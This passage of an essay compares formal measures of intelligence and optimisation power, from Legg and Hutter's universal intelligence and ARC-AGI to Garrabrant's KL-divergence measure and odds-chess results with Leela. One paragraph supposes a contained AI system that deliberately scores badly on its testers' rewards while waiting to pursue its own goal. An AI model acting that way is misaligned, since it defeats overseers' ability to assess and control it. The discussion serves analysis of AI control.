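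Legg and Hutter use reward in place of instructions, much as you give a dog food when it gets closer to doing what you want because you can't explain the task to it. Each environment therefore has its own goal, which the agent has to discover.

An agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and gets 1.0 per round after that. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually shrink or stop, so the environment determines how much an early reward is worth compared with a late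 one.

This limit also makes scores comparable. Yudkowsky had rejected average utility as a measure of intelligence because the numbers in a utility function have no fixed scale. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, rewards come from the environment on a scale from 0 to 1, and every agent faces the same environments.

The remaining step is to combine the scores. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. The weight of an environment halves with every extra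 bit in its shortest program. Adding everything up gives the agent's universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments that meet the limit on rewards, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$.

The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everybody who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Legg and Hutter give a formula with powers up to the fourth that also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 but then continues with 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10 because it follows from the simpler rule, and an agent that favours simple rules will also do well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

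A complicated environment can still be easy, however, because it could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Such rewards raise every agent's score equally and don't change the ranking, so the measure doesn't need a baseline of the kind that Yudkowsky's formula requires.

Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It collects nearly all the available reward in the environment that describes chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. A version that remembers two rounds would in general do better than one that remembers only one, and a version that plans ahead would do better still. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter.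 It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score. People would exploit the simplest environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human sense organs, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people.

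Nobody can calculate any of these scores exactly. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some run for ever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. Legg and Hutter accept this in a definition. They compare their definition with that of randomness, which mathematicians can define as the absence of pattern even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence has none.

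### The choice of reference machine

Even unlimited computing power would not determine who is more intelligent, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in one word. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

Suppose there are only three environments. Their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long on one machine, and three, two and one bits long on another. Agent A collects the full reward in the first environment only, and agent B collects it in the other two only.

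| Environment | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **A's total** | 0.5 | 0.125 | | |
| **B's total** | 0.375 | 0.75 | | |

A is more intelligent than B under the first machine, but B is six times as intelligent as A under the second, even though neither agent has changed.

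Legg and Hutter knew about this. Any reference machine can imitate any other given a suitable translation program, so switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most the length of a translator. That limit is reassuring when the programs are long and the translator is short. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, and in the example a change of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments.

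Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the problem can get. It describes an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Leike and Hutter then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible when measured with its own reference machine, but with the new one it scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

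For any agent that a computer could run, the same trick also gives a reference machine on which the agent scores as close to the maximum as we like. This is true even of an agent that does nothing, since the machine only has to give most of the weight to an environment that punishes any action. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. We could require that the machine be able to imitate some standard machine with only a short translator, but then we would have to choose the standard. This requirement wouldn't exclude much anyway, since making the programs for all the ordinary environments only about ten bits longer reduces their weight to a thousandth. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has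 no stable answer.

Yudkowsky's partial ordering needs no weights, but it can't rank any agent above another if we include all computable environments. It calls one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter also proved that this never happens, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes the alternative. Equal weights don't help either. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every search method does as well as every other when averaged equally over all possible problems of certain kinds. Legg and Hutter's measure escapes those theorems only because its weights are unequal, so its ranking depends on the choice of weights.

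Some critics reject the weights for a different reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the justification for the formula.

So the claim that AI systems are, or will be, more intelligent than people has to refer to a narrower set than all conceivable environments, such as the environments that exist on Earth or the work that people are paid to do. Within a set like that, one agent can do better than another at everything, and then the weights don't affect which one ranks higher. As long as AI systems are better at some tasks and people at others, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

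### Tests that people can run

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer generates random programs for a simple reference machine, and each program serves as an environment. The agent interacts with each environment for a while, and its AIQ is its average reward across them. Short programs are sampled more often than long ones, so a plain average already favours simple environments, without anyone having to find the shortest program for each environment. The test ranked several learning algorithms in a sensible order, but Legg and Veness used only one reference machine, so the result doesn't show how much the order would change on another.

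Another way round the problem is to count a program's running time as well as its length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests weighting environments by a rule of this kind. This is intuitive, since a short program that takes a billion years to run isn't simple in any practical sense. José Hernández-Orallo had already used a similar idea in his C-Test, which consists of letter sequences like those in an IQ test, each with a calculated complexity. One question is what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. (The answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one going backward from a and the other forward in steps of two.) People took the test, with plausible results. But Legg and Hutter object that continuing a sequence is passive, and that succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

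The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill with training data or by building in their own knowledge. For example, if two people play chess equally well, but one has been playing for a month and the other for ten years, the first is the quicker learner.

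His test, ARC (now ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to old puzzles should be little use. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 solved 75.7% of a non-public set of these puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. Newer models have since overtaken o3, but its two scores illustrate Hanson's point. Both lie on a production function, and a single figure for "o3's intelligence" would not show that the last twelve percentage points took nearly all the computing.

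The test's organisers have since released harder versions. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, they checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the AI systems of the time scored below 10%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and its scoring takes into account how many actions AI systems need to work out what to do, compared with people. These games are closer to Legg and Hutter's interactive environments than the original puzzles were.

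Legg and Hutter would not count how much computing an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we would not call it *more* intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would also accept a machine that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table as intelligent, as long as it does well in a wide range of environments. Their measure does reward learning efficiently, because an agent starts each environment without knowing what it is in and will collect more reward if it learns from fewer rounds. Chollet's definition makes this kind of efficiency central, while Yudkowsky's division was mainly about time, materials and computing.

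### What an agent did and what it would do

Legg and Hutter use an example to distinguish intelligence from success. Twenty ten-dollar notes lie on a table. A man points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and you get the note if you answer yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible person has seen the pattern. But if you say yes in the thirteenth round, the man will shoot you. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

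By Yudkowsky's measure, the dim player has exerted more optimisation power than the sensible one, assuming that both prefer to live. Universal intelligence ranks them the other way round, because it gives far more weight to games with a simple pattern and no gunman than to games with a gunman. Averaging Yudkowsky's bits over many attempts would reduce the effect of luck, but the average would still describe only one situation. Intelligence is about what an agent would achieve across many tasks and, on Yudkowsky's and Chollet's definitions, also about how efficiently it would do so.

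A system's power can fail to match its intelligence for years at a time. Cutting an AI system off from the world removes nearly all its power but not its intelligence, which a test inside its enclosure could still measure. Such a test would give some warning of how much power the system might have if it got out, but an imperfect one, because testers usually supply the goal. A system that ignores their rewards and waits for a chance to pursue its own goal could score badly in every environment they try and still be powerful later.

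The computing power a system needs affects how easily people can control it. A plan works equally well whether finding it took a data centre or a laptop, but a system that needs a data centre is easier to locate and switch off, and fewer copies of it can run at once. If developers later get the same performance from a laptop, the system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure stays the same, but containing it becomes much harder.

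## The impossibility result of 2023 and Garrabrant's measure

Legg and Hutter's scores use rewards that the environment supplies on a fixed scale. An agent's own utility function has no fixed scale, and Yudkowsky's count of bits avoids the problem by ignoring how much better one outcome is than another. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure that accounts for the size of these differences. They found that any such measure meeting six reasonable-sounding requirements is little more than expected utility in different units.

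*Towards Measures of Optimisation* was modelled on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. "Information" was a vague word until Shannon defined the information in an outcome as $-\log_2$ of its probability. Learning the result of a fair coin flip gives one bit, and learning which of eight equally likely cards someone drew gives three. The average information over all possible outcomes is called *entropy*. The same unit works for coins, cards and telegrams, and the two researchers hoped to find an equally universal unit for optimisation. They thought that getting the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

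### Six requirements and a seventh

The measure they wanted has three inputs: the baseline probabilities, the probabilities once the agent has acted, and the agent's utility function. Its output is a single number, which may be negative or infinite. The formal requirements are:

1. *Continuity.* A tiny change in the inputs should change the score only slightly. We never know probabilities or utilities exactly, so a score that jumped would be hard to rely on.
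2. *Rescaling makes no difference.* If we double every utility, the agent still makes the same choices, so its score should stay the same.
3. *Shifting makes no difference.* The same goes for adding five to every utility.
4. *Zero for no gain.* If expected utility is the same as in the baseline, the agent has done no optimising.
5. *More is better.* An action with higher expected utility should get a higher score. Together with the previous requirement, this makes improvements positive and harm negative.
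6. *Mixtures average out.* If a coin flip decides between two actions, the score should be the average of their two scores. This is equivalent to giving each outcome its own score and averaging, just as entropy averages the information in single outcomes.

The fifth requirement is the most debatable. Suppose you want money, and can either win £50 in a chess tournament or sell an old bicycle for £60. Under this requirement, selling the bicycle has to score higher, although winning the tournament is much harder. A measure that meets it therefore reflects how desirable a result is rather than how improbable it is, which is what the count of bits measured.

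The informal seventh requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". To be interesting, it should lead to insights that are hard to get from utility functions directly. The "not weird" part came from the failure of the researchers' own earlier attempt. They had measured every utility from the worst possible outcome, and asked what fraction of the baseline's expected utility came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The smaller the fraction, the higher the score. Take three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. All of the baseline's expected utility comes from the top two, so achieving the middle one scores zero bits. If we now add a disaster worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening, the score for the middle outcome rises to 0.58 bits. (The researchers thought such a disaster would push scores towards zero. In fact it pushes them towards Yudkowsky's original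 count, but a measure that depends on impossible events is weird either way.)

### Why the six requirements lead back to expected utility

Their Proposition 1 states that a measure meets the six formal requirements only if it is the expected value of the agent's own utility function, rescaled and shifted so that the baseline has an expected value of zero. In other words, it must have the form

$$\text{score} = \frac{E_a[u] - E_p[u]}{s}$$

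where $E_a[u]$ is expected utility once the agent has acted, $E_p[u]$ is expected utility in the baseline, and $s$ is a positive number that sets the units. The number $s$ may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the agent did.

The proof starts from the mixture requirement, which makes the score an average of scores for single outcomes. Some function $v$ therefore gives each outcome a number. The fifth requirement means that averaging $v$ must rank all gambles in the same order as averaging the utility function $u$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that two functions that rank every gamble the same way can differ only in scale and starting point, so $v$ and $u$ can differ only in these ways. The requirement of zero for no gain fixes the starting point, and only the scale remains open.

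That leaves some room for an interesting choice of $s$. It could be the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, but an impossible disaster would change that too. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested the standard deviation of utility in the baseline (its typical distance from the average). Impossible events don't affect the standard deviation, and it meets the six requirements as long as the baseline leaves the agent's utility uncertain. It may be a useful unit, but we would still be reporting a gain in expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore treat their result as moderately strong evidence, rather than proof, that no measure can meet all seven requirements.

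Another commenter doubted that a universal scale was possible. Suppose two AI systems are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. Should they get the same score because they are equally capable, or should the first score higher because it succeeds? One reply was that the first probably does have more optimisation power, even if the comparison is unfair. The example raises the same problem as Armstrong's sonnet-writer in the Andromeda galaxy, and a better choice of units won't solve it.

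### How the count of bits fails

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes an action might lead to, meets the requirements on rescaling, shifting and mixtures, and fails the other three. The researchers' counterexample uses three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Compare two actions:

- Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3. Chance would do at least as well two times in three, so it scores 0.58 bits.
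- An even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2. The best outcome is worth 1.58 bits and the worst is worth none, so the average is 0.79 bits.

The worse action gets the higher score. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits, so the harmful gamble scores higher than doing nothing and the certain, helpful action scores lower.

This happens because the bits act as a second utility function. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the best is 2.7 times as far above the worst as the middle one is. In the agent's own utility function, the best is only a third further above the worst than the middle one is. The bits are calculated from the baseline and the ranking, so they need not match the trade-offs the agent would accept.

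The count can also jump when a value changes only slightly. If we raise the value of the worst outcome from 0 towards 3, the score for the middle outcome stays at 0.58 bits. When the value reaches 3, every outcome is at least as good as the middle one, so the score drops to zero.

### The smallest disturbance that would do as well

If the six requirements together are too restrictive, we can drop one. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at MIRI, suggested a measure that doesn't satisfy the mixture requirement. We start with some measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether the change is good or bad. The agent's optimisation is then the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well as the agent did.

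To measure disturbance, he and the two researchers used *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose outcomes occur with probabilities $p$, but you designed a code for reporting them assuming the probabilities were $q$. The KL divergence is the average number of bits you waste per report as a result. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and infinite if an outcome possible under $p$ has zero probability under $q$.

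Garrabrant's measure puts the baseline first:

$$\text{score} = \min_{q\,:\,E_q[u]\, \geq\, E_a[u]} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Say an agent raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to 90%. With only two outcomes, no smaller change would do as well, so the score is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

The minimum matters when there are more outcomes. If the agent makes the middle of our three outcomes certain, it rules out the other two, so the disturbance it causes is infinite. But moving half of the worst outcome's probability to the best outcome would give the same expected utility of 3 with a disturbance of only 0.14 bits, so the agent gets credit for 0.14 bits.

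When an action makes things worse, the score is negative, and the score's magnitude is the smallest disturbance to the new situation that would restore the baseline's expected utility. The table compares the measures on the three-outcome example.

| What the agent secures | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits | Standard deviations above baseline | Garrabrant's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal chances of all three) | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
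| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Even chance of best and worst | 2 | 0.79 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 1.58 | 0.98 | infinite |

The last two columns order the actions the same way, because both follow expected utility. So if we fix a utility function and a baseline, the claim that an AI system outperforms people has a definite meaning under either measure, though the size of the gap depends on which measure we choose.

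The infinite score reflects a general property of Garrabrant's measure, which grows without limit as the failure rate approaches zero. On the task with a 50% baseline, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time scores 2.3 bits, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 4.0. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 1.7 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives at most one bit for this task. Certain failure scores only −1 bit under Garrabrant's measure. The researchers note that their way of scoring losses suits accidental damage. For deliberate sabotage, they suggest using the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as badly, which would give certain failure a score of negative infinity.

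Putting the baseline first also means that an agent that raises the chance of success from one in a million to 50% scores only about one bit, far less than an agent that raises it from 50% to 99.9%. The measure mostly rewards removing failures that would otherwise have been likely, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to reward hitting a tiny target. With the two distributions swapped, the first agent scores about 9 bits and the second just under 1. Certain success from a 50% baseline then scores exactly one bit, as in Yudkowsky's count. The researchers mention that other measures of disturbance are possible, but they don't compare them.

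Dropping the mixture requirement also has a drawback, which is that we can't score each outcome separately and then average the scores. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% or does nothing. The scores for the two options are 0.74 and 0, which average 0.37, but the overall chance of success is 70%, which scores only 0.13. Shannon's entropy is the average of the information in each outcome, and this measure has a counterpart to entropy but none to the information in a single outcome. After watching an AI system win one game, we couldn't say how many bits to assign to the win. We would need to know how often the system wins, and for a very reliable system the score would depend almost entirely on failures too rare to have shown up yet.

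### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, seems to offer a shortcut because it translates utility into bits. Wentworth starts from the fact that an efficient code uses short descriptions for common things, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". We can instead design a code that uses short descriptions for things we *want*. If we want a house, the code describes worlds with a finished house briefly and worlds with a pile of lumber at length. Building the house then shortens the description of the world.

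We get such a code by treating each outcome as if its probability were proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. An outcome's description length is then a constant minus its utility, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length. For outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the lengths are about 4.6, 1.6 and 0.6 bits, so the best outcome's description is four bits shorter than the worst's.

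But if we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the agent's preferences stay the same and the saving becomes eight bits. Each "bit" is one unit of utility, so it is just as arbitrary. Wentworth noticed this himself, but he was more interested in what the translation implies about goals and wasn't trying to provide a scale. The average description length equals the entropy of the world plus the KL divergence of its actual probabilities from those built into the code. Maximising utility therefore amounts to making the world more predictable and more like a particular target distribution.

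A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the missing scale could be inferred from behaviour. Real systems may not always choose the best option, but they choose better options more often, and how much more often depends on the size of the utilities. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses a model of this kind. It multiplies the utilities by whatever factor makes the model best predict the system's behaviour, so doubling the utilities halves the factor and leaves the score unchanged. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores one bit.

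A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores one bit, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. The score also depends on which variables we consider. Any system that behaves predictably looks perfectly goal-directed if we count the actions it took as its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system.

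### Altair's reply: optimisation without utility

Alex Altair, of the research group Dovetail, thinks the search for a measure based on utility was a mistake. He had tried one himself in 2012, dividing the rate of increase in expected utility by the current expected utility. The result changes if we add the same number to every outcome's utility. An increase in expected utility from 2.33 to 3 is a 29% gain, but if we first add five to every outcome's utility, the same increase is only a 9% gain.

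He now separates optimisation from agency. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a system optimises whenever its state moves up some ordering over time. A ball rolling to the bottom of a crater is an optimising system if lower positions rank higher, and so is a rocket that brings samples back to Earth. An ordering ranks states but doesn't measure *how much* better one is than another. Agents are a special case that needs a utility function, because they choose between actions with uncertain results.

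Altair's example, in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, has five states that rise in rank from A to E. An agent in state C can choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The agent's ranking of the states doesn't settle the choice. Natural selection involves no such choice, because mutations arise and some of their carriers die. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, doesn't involve one either. It repeatedly adjusts the network in whichever direction reduces the error.

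On this view, the count of bits fails requirements that a measure of optimisation doesn't need to meet. Altair does fix one oddity of the count, by subtracting the bits of the starting state from those of the final state. Staying in the same state then scores zero, and moving to a lower-ranked state scores below zero. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) he also proposes subtracting the average default change for systems that tend to drift up or down the ranking on their own.

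Some participants in the discussion doubted that the line between optimisation and agency is so clear. One pointed out that gradient descent seems to count as an agent if agents are systems "moved by reasons". Altair answered that he defines the word differently, and that calling gradient descent an agent would stray far from the word's ordinary meaning. A follow-up commenter objected that we can describe anything as having a utility function if we allow trivial ones, so Altair would need to explain why gradient descent doesn't have one. Dovetail does accept that definitions of optimisation can be oddly broad. According to its page *Defining optimization*, most of them count any system that settles into a stable state as optimising.

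A more serious objection is that we can't tell from an ordering which of two systems is the stronger optimiser when chance is involved. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that we have to give states numerical values to compare agents that reach different mixtures of them. Altair's bits can serve as those values, but the best agent is then the one that maximises expected bits, so we are back to maximising a numerical reward. Even without chance, we have to decide when to compare the agents, because one may be ahead after a year and another after ten. Dovetail largely concedes the point about comparisons. Its page *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an ordering is enough to show whether a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically takes a probability measure or even a utility function.

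Altair's distinction defends Yudkowsky's measure well as a description of balls, craters and natural selection. It helps less with the control argument, because that argument compares AI systems with people, and both choose under uncertainty. Altair himself expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents.

### Power as an assumption

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended with doubts about their project. They thought utility functions might already be the right mathematical description of optimisation, or that Altair might be right that utility functions have nothing to do with it. They also suspected that copying the form of Shannon's theory, without a definite use for the result, was the wrong way to look for a measure. They thought the most promising direction was to study sequences of optimisation events, because one of Shannon's requirements was that the information in independent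 events should add up.

Later formal work has mostly taken optimisation power as given instead of measuring it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats it as a setting that the modeller chooses, and so do Cross and colleagues, also at Dovetail. In their definition of an optimiser, the expected value of the agent's target never falls as the setting $k$ rises. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability concentrates at the highest possible value and the expected value approaches it.

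The $e^{kg}$ weighting from the railway junction example is the smallest disturbance, as measured by the swapped version of Garrabrant's measure, that achieves a given expected value. With random switches and an agent that shares people's values, this version gives 0.07 bits for $k=1$ and 1.4 bits for $k=10$. As $k$ increases further, the figure approaches the two bits that Yudkowsky's measure gives for certain success.

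But $k$ can't serve as a common scale. Doubling the agent's utilities has the same effect as doubling $k$, so its units are arbitrary, like those of Wentworth's bits. The definition also allows an optimiser that jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as $k$ is above zero. At $k = 0.001$, that optimiser would be perfect, while the one in the junction example would barely differ from chance.

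## Chess engines that start with missing pieces

Chess ratings measure players' strength with a formula based on the results of their games, and need neither a utility function nor an imagined world without the agent. In *odds chess*, an old custom, the stronger side starts with some of its pieces missing. Combining ratings with the results of odds games lets us estimate how much material better play can replace. Because each player is always trying to stop the other, this comes close to Armstrong's opposed optimisation power. It is also a small, clean test of the premise that a stronger optimiser achieves its goals.

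### Elo ratings

Most chess organisations use a rating system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating $R_A$ and player B has the rating $R_B$, A's expected score in a game between them is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.91, or odds of ten to one, and an 800-point gap means a hundred to one. After each game, a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one.

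The Elo scale is logarithmic, like bits, and each extra 120 points doubles the odds of winning. Adding 100 points to everybody's rating would change nothing, just like adding a constant to a utility function. But each point corresponds to a definite change in the odds, so its size isn't arbitrary. A rating only covers one game and one pool of opponents. The formula also assumes that a single number per player is enough to predict every pairing, which we will see fail badly in Go.

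The international chess federation, FIDE, requires a rating of about 2300 for the title of FIDE Master, about 2400 for International Master (IM) and about 2500 for grandmaster. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, is rated around 2850.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish would have to start without for him to beat it. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14, the version he played, at 3549. Elo's formula gave him one chance in 24,000 of beating Carlsen and one in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish from an even start, though he warns that such estimates are crude when the rating gap is very large. He removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at full strength.

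| Missing from Stockfish's side | Traditional value in pawns | Games | His win rate | Rating he would need to do as well from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 5 | About 50 | About 2% | About 2750 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | About 50% | About 3550 |
| Queen | 9 | 10 | About 90% | About 3900 |

These samples are small, and two wins in four games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. But if his chances without the handicap were one in a million, even a single win is strong evidence that the missing pieces greatly improved them.

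He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. At the start of a queen-odds game he had 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. Once both sides had traded their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had far fewer pieces left to set traps with.

The extra rook was much less useful because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. He was playing the opening on roughly equal terms, and Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference by the time the rook came into play. He lost about twenty games before his first draw, and needed about thirty more to win one.

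titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answers that the same reasoning would "prove" that Stockfish could beat him without a queen. He concludes that for any level of intelligence, there is some shortage of resources that it can't overcome.

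A handicap is worth more to a stronger player, however. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player of about International Master strength, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. Young children give away pieces so often that an extra one makes little difference. When titotal was a child, his father used to beat him while playing without a queen.

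### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish is a poor guide to what a chess engine can do without a queen. It chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. In an even game this makes it nearly unbeatable. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so this method does not favour the moves that people find hard to answer.

Suppose an engine in this position can either trade rooks or retreat a knight. After the trade, its position is bad but simple, and an amateur would win 95% of the time. After the retreat, its position is objectively worse, but the amateur has to find one difficult move to win, does so 60% of the time, and otherwise loses. An engine that assumes perfect replies will trade rooks, but one that predicts how amateurs play will retreat the knight, which raises its chances from 5% to 40%.

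*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the free chess site Lichess, compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If you choose each option a third of the time, nobody can exploit you, but you gain nothing against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that person every time, but loses to anyone who notices and plays scissors.

"Leela" is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses a neural network to judge positions. Its developers have made versions for odds chess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained a network on games in which Leela started without a knight and played against another engine that imitated strong human players. The network avoids trades, even when this makes its position objectively worse. It also favours strange pawn structures that its opponents will rarely have seen.

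The network soon beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The best earlier result by an engine under similar conditions was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches with grandmasters.

A stricter test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results. Players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, prize money for wins and draws, and in most games an extra rook. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, up to twelve games at a time. In the 31 rook-odds games it scored 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses against a field with an average rating of 2166. That is 71% of the points, which Elo's formula converts into a rating of 2321. (Many of the players were teenagers or children,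 who often improve faster than their ratings, so the field was probably somewhat stronger than it looks.)

No human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, which Lichess calculates by checking each move with Stockfish. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. The 97% figure is a little less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy falls when a player's moves reduce their winning chances, and someone who starts a rook up and wins can't have reduced theirs by much. The losses are more informative. Most came from deep complications rather than obvious blunders. Leela kept producing such positions until the human missed something, though a master-level player could usually have found the right moves with enough time.

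In early 2026 Kaufman, who runs the odds engines on his own computers, offered $300 to the first titled player who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games at "queen for knight". Leela starts these games without its queen, and the human starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (IMs) played at the slower speed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best was an IM who lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

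Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best blitz players, did no better with smaller handicaps. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura lost one blitz match 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, and was surprised that the rook didn't help him more.

The traditional piece values may explain part of his surprise. A rook is traditionally worth five pawns and a knight three, but Leela Chess Zero treats these as endgame values and estimates that starting a game without a rook is equivalent to losing only about four pawns, compared with three for a knight and eight for a queen. This also fits titotal's experience that two bishops were far more useful than a rook, though they are traditionally worth just one pawn more.

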